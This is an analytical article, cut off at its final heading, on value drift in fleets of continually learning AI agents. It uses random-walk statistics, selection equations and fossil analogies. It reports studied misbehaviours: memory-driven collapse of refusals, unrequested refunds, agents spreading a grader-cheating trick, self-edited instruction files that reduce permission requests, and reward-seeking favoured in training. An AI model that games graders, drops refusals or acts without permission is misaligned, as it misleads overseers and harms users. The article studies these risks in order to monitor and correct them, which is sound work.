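# Random and Common Value Drift in Populations of Continually Learning AI Agents

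## How agents change after release, and two ways a population can move

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can search files, run code, send messages or make payments for someone. A company that builds an agent usually runs many copies of it, each serving different people. Many agents now keep learning after release. They store notes about past jobs, rewrite their own instructions, or receive new weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine a model's responses) based on users' reactions. Much of what they learn is facts and skills, but some of it changes what they favour or are willing to do. Researchers call a lasting change of this kind value drift.

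Two hypothetical fleets each contain a thousand customer-service assistants. At release, all the assistants are identical and grant 20 of every 100 doubtful refund requests. In the first fleet, each assistant keeps private notes on its own customers. One meets a run of fraudsters and becomes strict, while another deals mostly with honest people and becomes generous. Six months later, some assistants grant 10 requests in 100 and others grant 30, but the fleet average is still 20. In the second fleet, the assistants keep no notes and all run on one model. The company retrains that model on customer ratings, and customers who get refunds leave better ratings. After six months, every assistant in this fleet grants 30.

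Someone who inspected one generous assistant from each fleet would see the same change in both, from 20 refunds to 30. The difference is visible only across the whole fleet. The first company pays out as much in refunds as before, but some of its customers are now treated more generously than others. The second company pays out 50% more and treats all its customers alike.

### Describing a population that moves

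Value drift is a lasting change in an agent's values, measured from its state at release. An assistant that moves from 20 refunds to 30 and stays there has drifted, but granting a few extra on a single busy afternoon doesn't count. A change can be drift even if it is an improvement, as when an assistant that was unfairly strict at release becomes fairer.

*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) illustrates why a mismatch present at the start needs to be separated from later drift. In its experiment, about 1,200 simulated people were given value profiles from the World Values Survey, an international poll of beliefs and attitudes, and debated subjects such as retirement age and retail unions in pairs. After each debate, each simulated person stored a summary that shaped its later debates. More than half failed to express their assigned values at the start, while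 only 2–7% drifted over repeated conversations. Anyone who compared only the assigned and final values would have blamed the conversations for a mismatch that mostly existed before they began.

A related term is goal drift, which *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues) defines as "an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time". That objective is one a person assigned, whereas value drift also covers dispositions that an agent carries from one assignment to the next.

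Two numbers describe a fleet on any measured value. The population mean is the average position of all its agents. In the first fleet, it is still 20 refunds after six months. The spread is the standard deviation of the agents' positions, which is roughly their typical distance from the mean. It is zero on release day, and it would be 10 if half the assistants granted 10 refunds and the other half granted 30.

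Idiosyncratic drift is change that occurs independently in each agent and has no preferred direction, as when one assistant happens to meet fraudsters and another does not. Common drift is change that all agents undergo together, as when the ratings make the whole second fleet more generous. It can be a trend, which continues in the same direction with every round of ratings. It can also be a common shock, such as a faulty batch of training data that makes every assistant stricter this month, when the next shock is as likely to make them all more lenient. Real fleets will usually show a mixture, and a simple statistical model can separate the parts using repeated measurements of many agents.

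An operator who dislikes the result has two basic remedies. One is a reset, which returns an agent fully or partly to a reference state, meaning a saved version of its weights, instructions and memory. For example, the first company could restore every assistant's notes to their release-day version each Sunday night. The other is re-aggregation, which combines the agents' separate states into one and gives it to all of them, as when a company averages the weights of a thousand separately trained assistants and installs the average in each.

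### The routes by which a deployed agent changes

*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory in a model's weights from memory in external stores, and memory about the user from memory of the agent's own experience. Whether a change is private or common depends on how many agents read from the place where it is stored, which neither distinction determines.

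Writing notes is the simplest way for an agent to change after release, and the notes are usually private to that agent. The agents in Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* each have their own workspace, files and memory. They run on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging channels. Such an agent writes a note after one job, and the software later adds it to the text the model reads before acting. The note can change the agent's behaviour a good deal without changing the model's weights.

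Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, stored users' preferences, such as thrift or impatience, in the memories of eight models, then gave them tasks to which those preferences did not apply. The models chose worse tool settings at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 when the memories were neutral. The researchers had refined their 105 scenarios to provoke this failure, so the figures measure how susceptible the models are, not how often the failure occurs in ordinary use.

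Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found in *Your Agent May Misevolve* that notes can also weaken refusals. They studied a coding agent that had distilled strategies from three rounds of software repair. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before the researchers added those strategies to its context, and 54.4% afterwards. The paper also describes a real counterpart to the refund example, in which a service agent's memory links refunds with good feedback and the agent then offers refunds that nobody requested.

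Many systems also let an agent revise its old notes. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, point out that this can make mistakes persist. A bad lookup in a fixed document spoils one answer, but when an agent repeatedly summarises its own summaries, a distortion in one version is carried into the next. New beliefs can matter as much as distorted ones. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, gives the example of an agent that comes to believe "LLM agents are a type of person". If its training had taught it to protect people, it could now apply that unchanged principle to LLM agents as well, and act quite differently.

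A self-edited instruction file affects an agent more than an ordinary note does, because the agent reads it at the start of its work whatever the task. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* sets out an agent's character and boundaries, and includes the line "This file is yours to evolve" and a request that the agent tell the user about any change. According to OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide*, the software inserts this file into normal sessions. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* reports that the agent maintained seven such files by itself, and that the one about the user contained a "Strategic decision filter" the user had never dictated. A sample memory log on the blog Seeking Gradient records an update to three instruction files that made acting the default and reduced requests for permission. The user wanted this update, but it still changed what the agent will do unasked, and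 it affects only that agent unless an operator copies the edited files to others.

Shared memory stores let many agents learn from one agent's experience. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memory files that developers can attach to a single user or to a whole organisation. An organisation-wide store might be read-only while each user's store accepts new entries, and these permissions determine whether a lesson stays with one agent. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a feature called dreaming, which can instead combine lessons from many sessions. It is a scheduled process that searches past sessions and memory stores for recurring mistakes and shared preferences, then rewrites the memories, with or without human review. Lessons can spread quickly through shared stores. Import AI (2026) reported that in a Google DeepMind trial with 100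 agents, a way of cheating the grading program spread through a shared library within 27 minutes.

Agents can also be exposed to the same influence without a shared store. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that many agents will work in the same environments, such as a company's code repository or a popular website, and treats this as a separate pathway for misaligned behaviour to spread.

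Weight updates from user feedback are mostly common to all agents, since a provider normally serves one model to everybody. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, can release a retrained model as often as every five hours. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that robots in a fleet can make correlated errors when they share a checkpoint (a saved set of weights).

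But weight updates can be personal too. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains a model on what happens after each of its actions. A user who asks the same question again signals dissatisfaction, and a remark such as "you should have checked the file first" also indicates what to do differently. In simulations with users from several professions, the model adapted to a user's preferences after about ten sessions. *MetaClaw* (2026) describes a personal agent that builds up a library of written skills and also retrains its weights while the user is asleep, in a meeting or not using the keyboard. Deleting the skill library would therefore undo only part of that agent's drift.

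Agents that learn privately can still drift in the same direction. If customers everywhere are happier when they get refunds, a thousand assistants with separate notebooks may all write down the same lesson, and the population mean will move even though no assistant saw another's notes.

### Safety tests assume that the model stays fixed

Developers and government institutes test a model before release on the assumption that users will get the same model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) summarises the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, without the freezing step. CodeBot passes a test of whether it refuses to write malware. Users then object to some of its refusals, often truthfully saying that they are security professionals with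 a legitimate need. CodeBot's weights update towards whatever satisfies users, and over thousands of conversations its threshold for refusing shifts without anyone attacking it. The test result was correct when it was recorded, but it no longer describes the model people are using.

The Oxford paper limits this argument to changes in weights and excludes memory, arguing that one can delete a harmful document but cannot reliably remove a harmful habit from a network. That reasoning is sound for repair but too narrow for testing, since Shao and colleagues saw refusals fall by 45 percentage points with the weights unchanged. The effects of memory are also hard to test in advance. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* observes that an auditor could perhaps fabricate a memory as large as the one an agent will accumulate, but could not reproduce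 the long chain of events that determines which memories survive. A later Redwood post, *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, finds that companies' risk reports commonly rely on assessments made before deployment. It credits Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model with discussing the spread of misalignment during use, but objects that the report's overall assessment still treats the model's initial motivations as representative of the whole period.

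The two fleets need different tests. In the first fleet, one assistant's test results apply to the other 999 on release day. Once the assistants have accumulated private notes, testing one reveals little about the rest, so the company has to sample many. In the second fleet, one assistant's results apply to all the others, but only until the next update. Cursor runs its tests before each new release, which is feasible with one model but would be far more work with a thousand diverging ones.

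A frozen model is not necessarily safe either. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues that a fixed system degrades or needs human intervention as the world changes, while a learning system could adapt to new safety rules without retraining from scratch. This is a good reason to update agents, but it does not make an old test valid for an agent that has since changed. An operator could address much of the paper's concern by updating agents periodically and testing each update.

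The extent of the problem today is also open to dispute. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes current language models as largely static, because training on new tasks tends to damage performance on old ones, but warns that continual learning could accidentally erode safety training. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examined the stronger hypothesis that an aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, and judged it probably false for current agents. Their small experiment found little drift in one model and a rise in misalignment in another that later reversed. An out-of-date test therefore leaves an agent's present values unknown, but does not show that they have become worse.

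### What a remedy would have to correct

Suppose both companies want their assistants back at 20 refunds. If the first company could average its assistants' states, and if behaviour followed the average, the strict and generous assistants would cancel out and all of them would return to 20. Averaging the second fleet's thousand identical models would leave them all at 30. A full reset would return either fleet to 20 at once, but it would also discard anything useful the assistants had learned, and the second fleet would start to climb again as soon as the next ratings arrived. A partial clean-up might fail even sooner, because assistants with fresh weights can pick up the old habit if they keep reading an old shared store.

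So the choice of remedy depends on facts that can't be learned by inspecting a single agent, including how independent the agents' changes are, whether the cause is still active, and how quickly drift builds up between corrections. The question is which kind of drift can be corrected by resets, which kind by re-aggregation, and under what conditions.

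## A model of drift in a population, and how to tell its parts apart

Agents with private notebooks spread apart but did not shift as a group, while the fleet with a retrained model shifted without spreading. Most real fleets will do some of both. An operator who has measured the agents can use a simple statistical model, a random walk with a trend, to work out how much of the movement came from each source.

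### The drift equation

Suppose that a test places each agent on a scale, such as the number of refunds it grants per 100 doubtful requests, and that time passes in equal steps. In step t, agent i moves by

m + c·z(t) + s·e(i, t)

The trend m is the same for every agent at every step, whether the agents share a model or separately learn the same lesson. All agents share z(t), a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so c is the size of a typical common shock. The random number e(i, t) has the same mean and standard deviation but is drawn separately for each agent, so s is the size of a typical idiosyncratic shock. These random numbers are all independent.

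An agent's position after t steps is the sum of its moves. The trend adds the same amount m at every step, so it contributes mt. The random shocks partly cancel. They are independent, so their variances add, and t shocks of variance s² have a total variance of s²t and a standard deviation of s√t. Over four times as many steps, the trend's contribution quadruples, but the standard deviation of the shocks' total only doubles.

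For a fleet of N agents, this gives:

- an expected movement of the population mean of mt;
- a spread of s√t;
- a variance of the population mean, around its expected position, of c²t + s²t/N.

The spread does not depend on m or c, because anything that moves all agents equally leaves the distances between them unchanged. The variance of the mean includes the full variance of the common shocks, but averaging over N agents divides the idiosyncratic variance by N. Adding agents therefore shrinks only the idiosyncratic term.

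Suppose a fleet of 100 assistants all start at 20 refunds, with m = 0.1, c = 0.3 and s = 1. After 100 steps, the trend has moved the expected mean to 30 refunds, and the spread among assistants is 10. Common shocks make the mean uncertain by 3 refunds and idiosyncratic shocks by 1, for a combined uncertainty of √(9 + 1), or about 3.2. The trend is only a tenth the size of a typical idiosyncratic shock at each step, but it accumulates because its direction never changes. If the mean is exactly 30, about 16 of the 100 assistants will still be stricter than they were at release.

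| Steps | Movement due to trend | Spread | Uncertainty of mean from common shocks | Uncertainty of mean from idiosyncratic shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 400 | 40 | 20 | 6 | 2 |

With 10,000 assistants instead of 100, the total uncertainty after 100 steps would fall only from 3.2 to 3.0. The common shocks responsible for this are hard to notice in individual agents. The correlation between two agents' moves is c²/(c² + s²), which is 0.08 here, and someone who compared a few pairs might reasonably conclude that the moves were unrelated. Yet 100 agents with this correlation estimate the mean only about as precisely as 11 independent agents would, and no fleet could estimate it more precisely than 12 independent agents.

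Copies of one model are unlikely to be independent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports a preregistered evaluation of 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents were instances of the same model, both failed on 90.0% of the missions on which at least one failed. The association was significantly weaker when the second agent was a different model. These results make c = 0 a poor default for agents that share weights, but they don't provide a value for c, because the experiment measured failures within a mission, where a bad handoff can itself spread an error.

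"Common" and "directional" are separate properties. A common shock moves the whole fleet but gives no reason to expect further movement in the same direction. A steady trend can also be private to one agent. For example, one assistant may serve a district full of fraudsters and become stricter every week, while another becomes steadily more generous. If these private trends average to zero, they leave the mean unchanged, but the spread grows in proportion to t instead of √t. The equation above leaves out private trends, and an operator can check whether that is safe by plotting the spread against time.

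### Why learning can produce a random walk

Chance differences between customers are one source of random steps. Another is learning itself, which can keep changing a network after its performance has settled. Neuroscientists call this representational drift, which *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) defines as a change in a network's internal representation of a task without a change in performance. This is possible because many settings of the weights perform equally well.

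Pashakhanloo's *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* works out the mechanism for small networks that keep learning from one example at a time. Each example changes the weights slightly, even in a fully trained network. If a change makes performance worse, later examples correct it, so fluctuations in that direction stay within limits. But nothing corrects changes that move the network towards another equally good solution, so they add up to a random walk.

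In one of these networks, the task is to compress each input into a few numbers, and any rotation of those numbers preserves the information. Pashakhanloo found that features of the input that the network had learned to ignore still kept the representation rotating. When those features vary independently and have low variance, the rate of diffusion grows with the cube of the learning rate, so doubling the learning rate makes diffusion eight times as fast. A network trained on images of handwritten digits drifted in the same way. The mathematics covers linear networks with small learning rates and an unchanging source of data, although a simulation of a nonlinear network showed a similar effect. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) links the amount and organisation of drift to the constraints that different training algorithms impose to protect old knowledge.

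None of this work measured values, and a rotation that leaves every output unchanged is not value drift. The mechanism could produce value drift where two solutions are equally good on the training data but lead to different behaviour on other inputs. For example, customer ratings may strongly reward refunds but contain almost no information about how an assistant should handle a rare request for another customer's address. Updates made for other reasons could then change how the assistant handles that request, in either direction.

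Whether such noise is common or idiosyncratic depends on how the operator trains the agents. It is idiosyncratic when each assistant trains on its own conversations, because each then receives a different sequence of random changes. When a single model serves everyone, the same changes reach every agent, and the noise acts as a common shock.

### Restoring forces

A pure random walk can drift without limit, but influences such as a fixed instruction file or complaints about extreme decisions may pull real agents back. Suppose that at each step an agent loses a fraction k of its displacement from release. This multiplies its variance by (1 − k)², which is roughly 1 − 2k when k is small, and the new idiosyncratic shock adds s². The variance therefore levels off at about s²/(2k), and the spread at about s/√(2k). The expected movement of the mean levels off at m/k, where the pull back offsets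 the trend.

With k = 0.02 in the worked example, the spread settles at about 5 and the fleet's mean settles at 25 refunds, 5 above its release level. The restoring force keeps the mean from rising further, but the mean stays at 25 for as long as the push continues.

What the agents return to also matters. If they are drawn towards one another, perhaps because they read each other's notes, the spread still levels off. But these pulls cancel in the average, so the population mean can wander or follow a trend just as it would without them. A stable spread is therefore weak evidence that a fleet is anchored to its release state.

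Bhardwaj and colleagues use a continuous-time version of the same equation for a single agent:

dD = (α − γD)dt + σdW

Here D is a drift score, α is a steady push, γ is the strength of the restoring force, and σdW is random noise. The score settles around a mean of α/γ with a variance of σ²/(2γ), which matches the results above with α in place of m and γ in place of k. By default, 60% of the score reflects broken rules and 40% reflects the distance between the agent's recent actions and a baseline. The score measures the size of the drift but not its direction, so an assistant that had become strict and one that had become generous could have the same D. The fleet's average D could therefore rise whether the agents had spread out or had all shifted together.

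*A Stochastic Dynamical Theory of LLM Self-Adversariality* (2025) proposes a different equation for the severity x of bias as a model reasons. The expected change in x is αx(1 − x) − βx² + γ, where the first term represents bias that reinforces itself, the second the damping effect of alignment training, and the third bias that arises spontaneously. The paper describes runaway growth above a critical severity when α is larger than β, but the equation does not produce this behavior. With γ at zero, the expected change is positive when x is between 0 and α/(α + β) and negative above that, so the severity tends to settle near α/(α + β). Strong self-reinforcement raises this level but does not make the process unstable.

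A third model, in which alignment drift is a diffusion process that diverges after about 1,000 interactions, appears in the literature only through a mistaken citation. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, attributes it to Lam and colleagues, but their paper contains no such model and no simulations. It has a theorem about the accuracy of stored memories. If each rewriting adds an error of at most ε, then T rewritings add at most Tε, and periodic correction against an unaltered log limits the total to roughly what can build up between corrections. The Tε bound is a worst case, in which all the errors point the same way. Independent errors with no preferred direction would typically add up to closer to ε√T.

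The equations for D and x each describe one agent, so we need measurements of many agents to separate noise that the whole fleet shares from noise that is private to each agent.

### Estimating the three parts from measurements

An operator who gives the same agents the same test at every step can estimate m, s² and c². The average change in the fleet's mean per step estimates m. The variance of individual agents' moves around the fleet's average move estimates s². The variance of the fleet's average move across steps estimates c² + s²/N, so subtracting s²/N gives an estimate of c². In the worked example, the fleet's average move has a variance of 0.10 and s²/N is 0.01, which leaves 0.09 for c².

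In a short record, the trend is the least certain of the estimates. It is estimated as the total movement of the mean divided by t, so its variance is c²/t + s²/(Nt). In a large fleet the second term is negligible and the standard error is about c/√t, so adding more agents barely reduces it. In the example, the trend is 1.6 standard errors from zero after 25 steps and 3.2 after 100. It reaches two standard errors after 40 steps with 100 agents, and would still take 36 steps with an unlimited number. Testing more often within the same period doesn't help much either, because the estimate depends only on the mean's starting and ending values.

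A simulation from evolutionary biology confirms the formula. In Ergon (2026), *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data*, 1,000 simulated lineages each had a mean step of 0.1 and a step variance of 0.1, as did the fleet's mean in the example. With small measurement errors and 900 steps between the first and last samples, the estimated mean step had a standard error of 0.0106. The formula gives √(0.1/900), or 0.0105.

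It is a mistake to treat 100 agents as 100 independent pieces of evidence for a trend. After 100 steps, dividing the spread of 10 by √100 gives a standard error of 1, so the mean appears to be ten standard errors from its starting point. This is enough to establish that the population mean has moved, but not that a trend moved it. If m were zero and c still 0.3, the same calculation would give a statistically significant shift in more than half of all fleets, and an operator who extrapolated from that shift would be forecasting from noise.

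#### Similarity of direction

Most operators will test several values at once, such as leniency, candour and willingness to act without permission. Each agent's displacement is then a multidimensional vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar their directions are. The cosine is 1 when two agents drift in the same direction and averages about zero when they drift independently.

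Suppose that m, c and s in the example describe the overall size of each kind of movement across many such values. The typical cosine between two agents' displacements would be about 0.09 after one step, 0.25 after 25 and 0.52 after 100. Without the trend, it would stay at 0.08 however long the fleet ran. Similarity alone shows that the agents share some source of drift, and growth in similarity points to a trend. An operator can also compare the direction of the fleet's average movement in one month with its direction in the next, which will be similar under a trend but unrelated under common shocks.

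#### Repeated runs of a whole population

Researchers who can restart the population can do better by returning every agent to its reference state and running the whole fleet again with fresh random events. A trend recurs in every run, while common shocks make the population mean differ between runs and idiosyncratic shocks make agents differ within a run. If the trend is constant, four runs of 25 steps estimate it as precisely as one run of 100 steps.

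Pashakhanloo used this approach with single networks, starting many runs from one trained network and giving each a different random sample of data. In a study of a fleet, the researcher also has to redraw the common events for each run. If every run includes the same faulty batch of training data, the effect of that batch will look like a trend. Runs can rarely be repeated outside the laboratory, because a deployed population, such as the agents on the social network Moltbook, goes through its history only once.

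#### Measurement error

The calculations so far assume that the test measures each agent's position exactly. But an assistant that would grant 20% of all doubtful requests will not grant exactly 20 in every sample of 100. Chance alone gives this count a standard deviation of 4, so a fleet of identical assistants would appear to have a spread of about 4 on release day. An operator needs to estimate this error, for example by testing the same agent twice, and subtract its variance from the measured variance. Errors can also be common to the whole fleet, as when the company switches to a stricter grader between tests and every agent seems to have moved.

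Ergon's simulations suggest that measurement error harms the estimate of the step variance more than the estimate of the mean step. With errors as large as those typical of fossil data, the average estimate of the mean step stayed at 0.100. But the estimated step variance was negative, which is impossible for a real variance, in 397 of 1,000 simulations with regular sampling and 439 with irregular sampling. An operator with a noisy test may therefore get a usable estimate of the trend but learn very little about the size of the shocks.

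Noise can also imitate a restoring force. To look for such a force in long conversations, *Drift No More?* (2025) regresses each change in a drift score on the score's current level:

change in D = a + b·D + noise

A negative b means that high scores tend to fall, and the resting level is −a/b. But a measurement that is too high by chance will also tend to be followed by a lower one, even if the agent has not changed. For pure measurement noise around a fixed level, the correlation between the score and its next change is −0.71, so the paper's rank correlations of below −0.7 could come largely from noise. Measuring each agent several times at every step would help to separate real changes in the agent from noise.

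### The precedent in fossils

Palaeontologists face a similar problem when they ask whether a lineage evolved in a consistent direction. In 2007 Gene Hunt published a survey of more than 250 sequences of fossil traits, such as body size and shell shape. He compared how well three models fitted each sequence, using the likelihood of the data adjusted for the number of parameters. In the directional model, the expected change between two samples is the mean step multiplied by the number of steps, and the variance of the change grows with the number of steps. The random-walk model is the same but with a mean step of zero. In the stasis model, the trait fluctuates around a fixed level. The directional model had the strongest support in only 5% of the sequences, and the rest divided almost equally between random walks and stasis.

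The 5% includes only sequences in which a trend was detectable, so the true share may be higher. *Through Time and Across Traits*, a study of human evolution, notes that a small mean step combined with a large step variance looks like noise over short intervals and like a trend over long ones. Noise can also look like a trend. Ergon shows two simulated histories of one system, with a mean step of 0.1 and a step variance of 10, that appear to trend in opposite directions.

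More samples do not guarantee that the type of change will be identified correctly. Hohmann, Koelewijn and colleagues (2024), in *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions*, simulated stasis and random walks with and without a trend, then tested how well standard methods could identify them. For the random walks, support for the correct model fell as the series became longer. The longer series sampled a fixed interval more densely, so they had more data points but covered no more time.

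A fossil lineage is usually a single series, so Hunt's comparison could not separate common shocks from idiosyncratic ones. An operator with a fleet can run the comparison twice, once on the population mean and once on the agents' deviations from it. The results may well differ. For example, the mean could still be following a trend even though the deviations show a restoring force and their spread levelled off long ago.

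## When independent drift does harm or moves the average

For some purposes, such as the first company's total refund bill, drift doesn't matter if the population mean stays at its release level. But many harms do not cancel out across agents, so drift can cause them even when the mean hasn't moved. Once agents differ, any process that copies some of them more than others can also move the mean, even if each agent's own drift is random.

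### Harm that begins at a threshold

Suppose an operator scores each agent on its willingness to act without permission, with 0 as the level at release. An agent above 20 deletes files without asking, an agent below −20 asks so many questions that it finishes nothing, and agents in between are harmless. The scores of 10,000 agents drift with a typical idiosyncratic shock of 1 per step, no trend and no common shocks.

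After 100 steps the spread is 10. Both thresholds are two standard deviations from the mean, and 4.55% of a normal distribution lies beyond them, so about 455 agents are harmful. The mean is still about zero because about as many agents have become timid as reckless. After 400 steps the spread is 20, and about 3,170 agents are harmful.

| Steps | Spread | Harmful agents out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
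| 25 | 5 | fewer than 1 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 47 |
| 100 | 10 | 455 |
| 200 | 14.1 | 1,573 |
| 400 | 20 | 3,173 |

An audit of the whole fleet after 25 steps might well find no agent over the threshold, and one after 50 steps would find only a few dozen. Neither would give much warning that the number will grow tenfold over the next 50 steps. These figures assume that drift consists of many small changes. If a single misleading note can change an agent's values a lot, a few agents will cross the threshold early, when the table shows almost none.

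The table counts only the agents over the line at one moment. Others have crossed it and drifted back, so roughly 800 will have been harmful at some point in the first 100 steps. The larger number matters if the harm is irreversible, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a file.

Common drift, unlike independent drift, makes either all the agents harmful or none of them. If all 10,000 had moved together to 10, none would be harmful, but at 21 all of them would be. Both kinds of drift together can do more harm than either alone. With a trend of 0.1 per step added to the independent drift, about 1,600 agents are harmful after 100 steps instead of 455, and all but about a dozen of them are reckless.

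### How selection turns spread into movement of the mean

An operator might overwrite the notes of the worst-rated assistant with those of the best-rated one, or users might abandon the agents they like least. Both are forms of selection, in which some agents' states leave more copies than others. In 1970 George Price, who worked on the theory of evolution, published an equation for the effect of selection on an average. The change in a population's mean equals the covariance between the trait and the relative number of copies, plus the average change that happens in the copying itself:

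change in mean = Cov(w, x) + E(w·Δx)

Here x is an agent's position, w is the number of copies it leaves divided by the fleet average, and Δx is the difference in position between a copy and its original. E is the average over the original agents. Biologists call the covariance the selection term and call the remainder the transmission term.

For example, three assistants grant 10, 20 and 30 refunds. The company replaces the strictest assistant's notes with a copy of the most generous one's, so the values of w are 0, 1 and 2. The fleet now grants 20, 30 and 30, and its mean has risen from 20 to 26.7 although no assistant has learned anything. The covariance gives the same rise of 6.7, because the average of w·x is 26.7 and the product of the two averages is 20. If the company also passed every assistant's notes through a summariser that made each assistant grant 2 fewer refunds, the transmission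 term would be −2 and the mean would rise by only 4.7.

Selection in a large fleet may be much gentler. Suppose agents leave copies in proportion to exp(qx), where q is the strength of selection. With q = 0.02, an agent that scores 10 points more than another leaves 22% more copies. A normal distribution with mean 0 and variance V is proportional to exp(−x²/2V). Multiplying this by exp(qx) and completing the square gives a curve proportional to exp(−(x − qV)²/2V), with the same width but centred on qV, so each round moves the mean by q times the variance. With a variance of 100 the mean moves by 2, so five rounds of mild selection move the fleet as far as the trend of 0.1 did in 100 steps. If the spread doubles from 10 to 20, the shift per round quadruples to 8.

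Independent drift creates the variance that selection acts on. If a large fleet starts out identical, drifts with shocks of size 1 and undergoes this selection at every step, its mean moves by 0.02 in the first step, 0.04 in the second and so on. The total movement is 1.1 after 10 steps and 6.5 after 25, compared with 1.0 and 2.5 for a trend of 0.1 per step. On a plot of the fleet's mean, this looks like a strengthening trend. An operator who tracked individual agents between copyings would find no trend, because all the movement comes from replacement. Distinguishing selection from a trend therefore requires records of which agent's state was copied to which.

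Selection can also overcome a restoring force that would otherwise keep a fleet safe. The earlier restoring force of 2% per step holds the spread at 5, which leaves fewer than one agent in 10,000 beyond the threshold of 20. Adding selection of strength 0.02 pushes the mean up by 0.02 × 25, or 0.5, per step. In a very large fleet, the restoring force balances this push only when the mean reaches 25, where about 84% of the agents are harmful.

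### Averaging with peers and copying the successful

Agents that learn from one another don't necessarily move the mean, because equal pulls between them cancel. If the whole fleet pairs off at random and both agents in each pair move to their midpoint, the variance halves. Two rounds would reduce a spread of 10 to 5, and the number of harmful agents from 455 to fewer than one.

Random copying also leaves the mean unchanged on average, but any single round can move it. Suppose each agent replaces its state with that of an agent picked at random. Some states will be copied several times and others not at all, so the mean moves by a random amount with a standard deviation of about the spread divided by √N. With a spread of 10, that is 1 point for 100 agents and 0.1 for 10,000. Copying therefore turns independent differences into a small common shock, which biologists call genetic drift when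 it happens to genes.

Copying that favours one kind of behaviour moves the mean in a consistent direction. If both members of each pair adopt the higher of their two positions, the mean rises by 0.56 times the spread, or 5.6 points when the spread is 10.

Such a bias can arise without anyone intending it. An agent that rarely stops to ask permission may finish more jobs than a cautious one, and so write more notes to a shared memory store. The incautious agent then has more influence, even if every reader gives each note equal weight. An operator who wants a fair average therefore has to give equal weight to each agent rather than to each note.

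### Selection during training

The same equation applies inside a single model. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) treats the model's possible outputs as the population and the change in each output's probability as its number of copies. If the trait is a property of the text, such as flattery, a given output has the same amount of it before and after the update, so the transmission term is zero and the covariance accounts for the whole change in the trait's average. Every agent that runs on the updated model inherits this change, so selection among one model's outputs causes common drift across the fleet.

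A trait can become more common in this way without being rewarded itself, as long as it tends to occur in outputs that are rewarded. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. They first demonstrated it with a simple table of 512 prompts, each with 16 possible answers, where the reward depended only on the answer's quality. Traits that were positively correlated with quality became more common, and those that were negatively correlated became rarer. A trait that appeared in none of the answers could not change in frequency.

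They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included an answer suggested by another person, and correct answers earned a reward whether or not they matched the suggestion. The suggestions were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the condition. After 100 updates, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. With four options, following suggestions that are right that often beats guessing, so agreement was correlated with reward during training. The sum of the covariances closely matched the measured change. The experiment is good evidence for the mechanism, but it used one small model and three runs per condition, so it gives little indication of how strong the mechanism is in larger systems.

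How fast a trait spreads also depends on how common it is at first. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning helps to predict its frequency afterwards, but that the frequency can change dramatically during training. Predictions of these changes were more accurate when they also used the behaviour's advantage, meaning its reward relative to the alternatives. In the report's formula, a behaviour gains weight with each batch in proportion to π·Ā, where π is the fraction of attempts in which it appears and Ā is its average advantage. At equal advantage, a behaviour found in 10% of attempts therefore gains weight ten times as fast as one found in 1%.

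Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to identify which training pressures make a trait more common. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for quantifying those pressures, and tests it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. The goal is to help researchers use measurements to settle questions they now mostly debate in words, and to find interventions that remove the cause of a misaligned trait.

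Selection could push even agents with different jobs in the same direction. Refund decisions and software repair require different skills, but both kinds of agent have graders, and a habit of working out what the grader will reward could help with either job. *Physics of RL* explores this with a toy model that classes each attempt as reward-seeking or not. In this model, reward-seeking comes to dominate if it performs better from the start or improves faster with practice. More training environments help it further, provided the habit and its associated skill carry over between environments. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it dominates.

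The post presents this as a hypothesis and says several of the model's assumptions are unrealistic, including that skill gained without reward-seeking doesn't help a reward-seeker. Readers added that arithmetic and abstract reasoning also carry over between tasks, so varied training should favour useful general skills too.

It is less clear how closely selection among deployed agents' memories resembles selection in training. One commenter on Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* sees no clear structural difference if memories compete in distinct rounds and a reward determines which survive, but says the dynamics might differ because memories can also spread in other ways.

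### More ways to be misaligned than aligned

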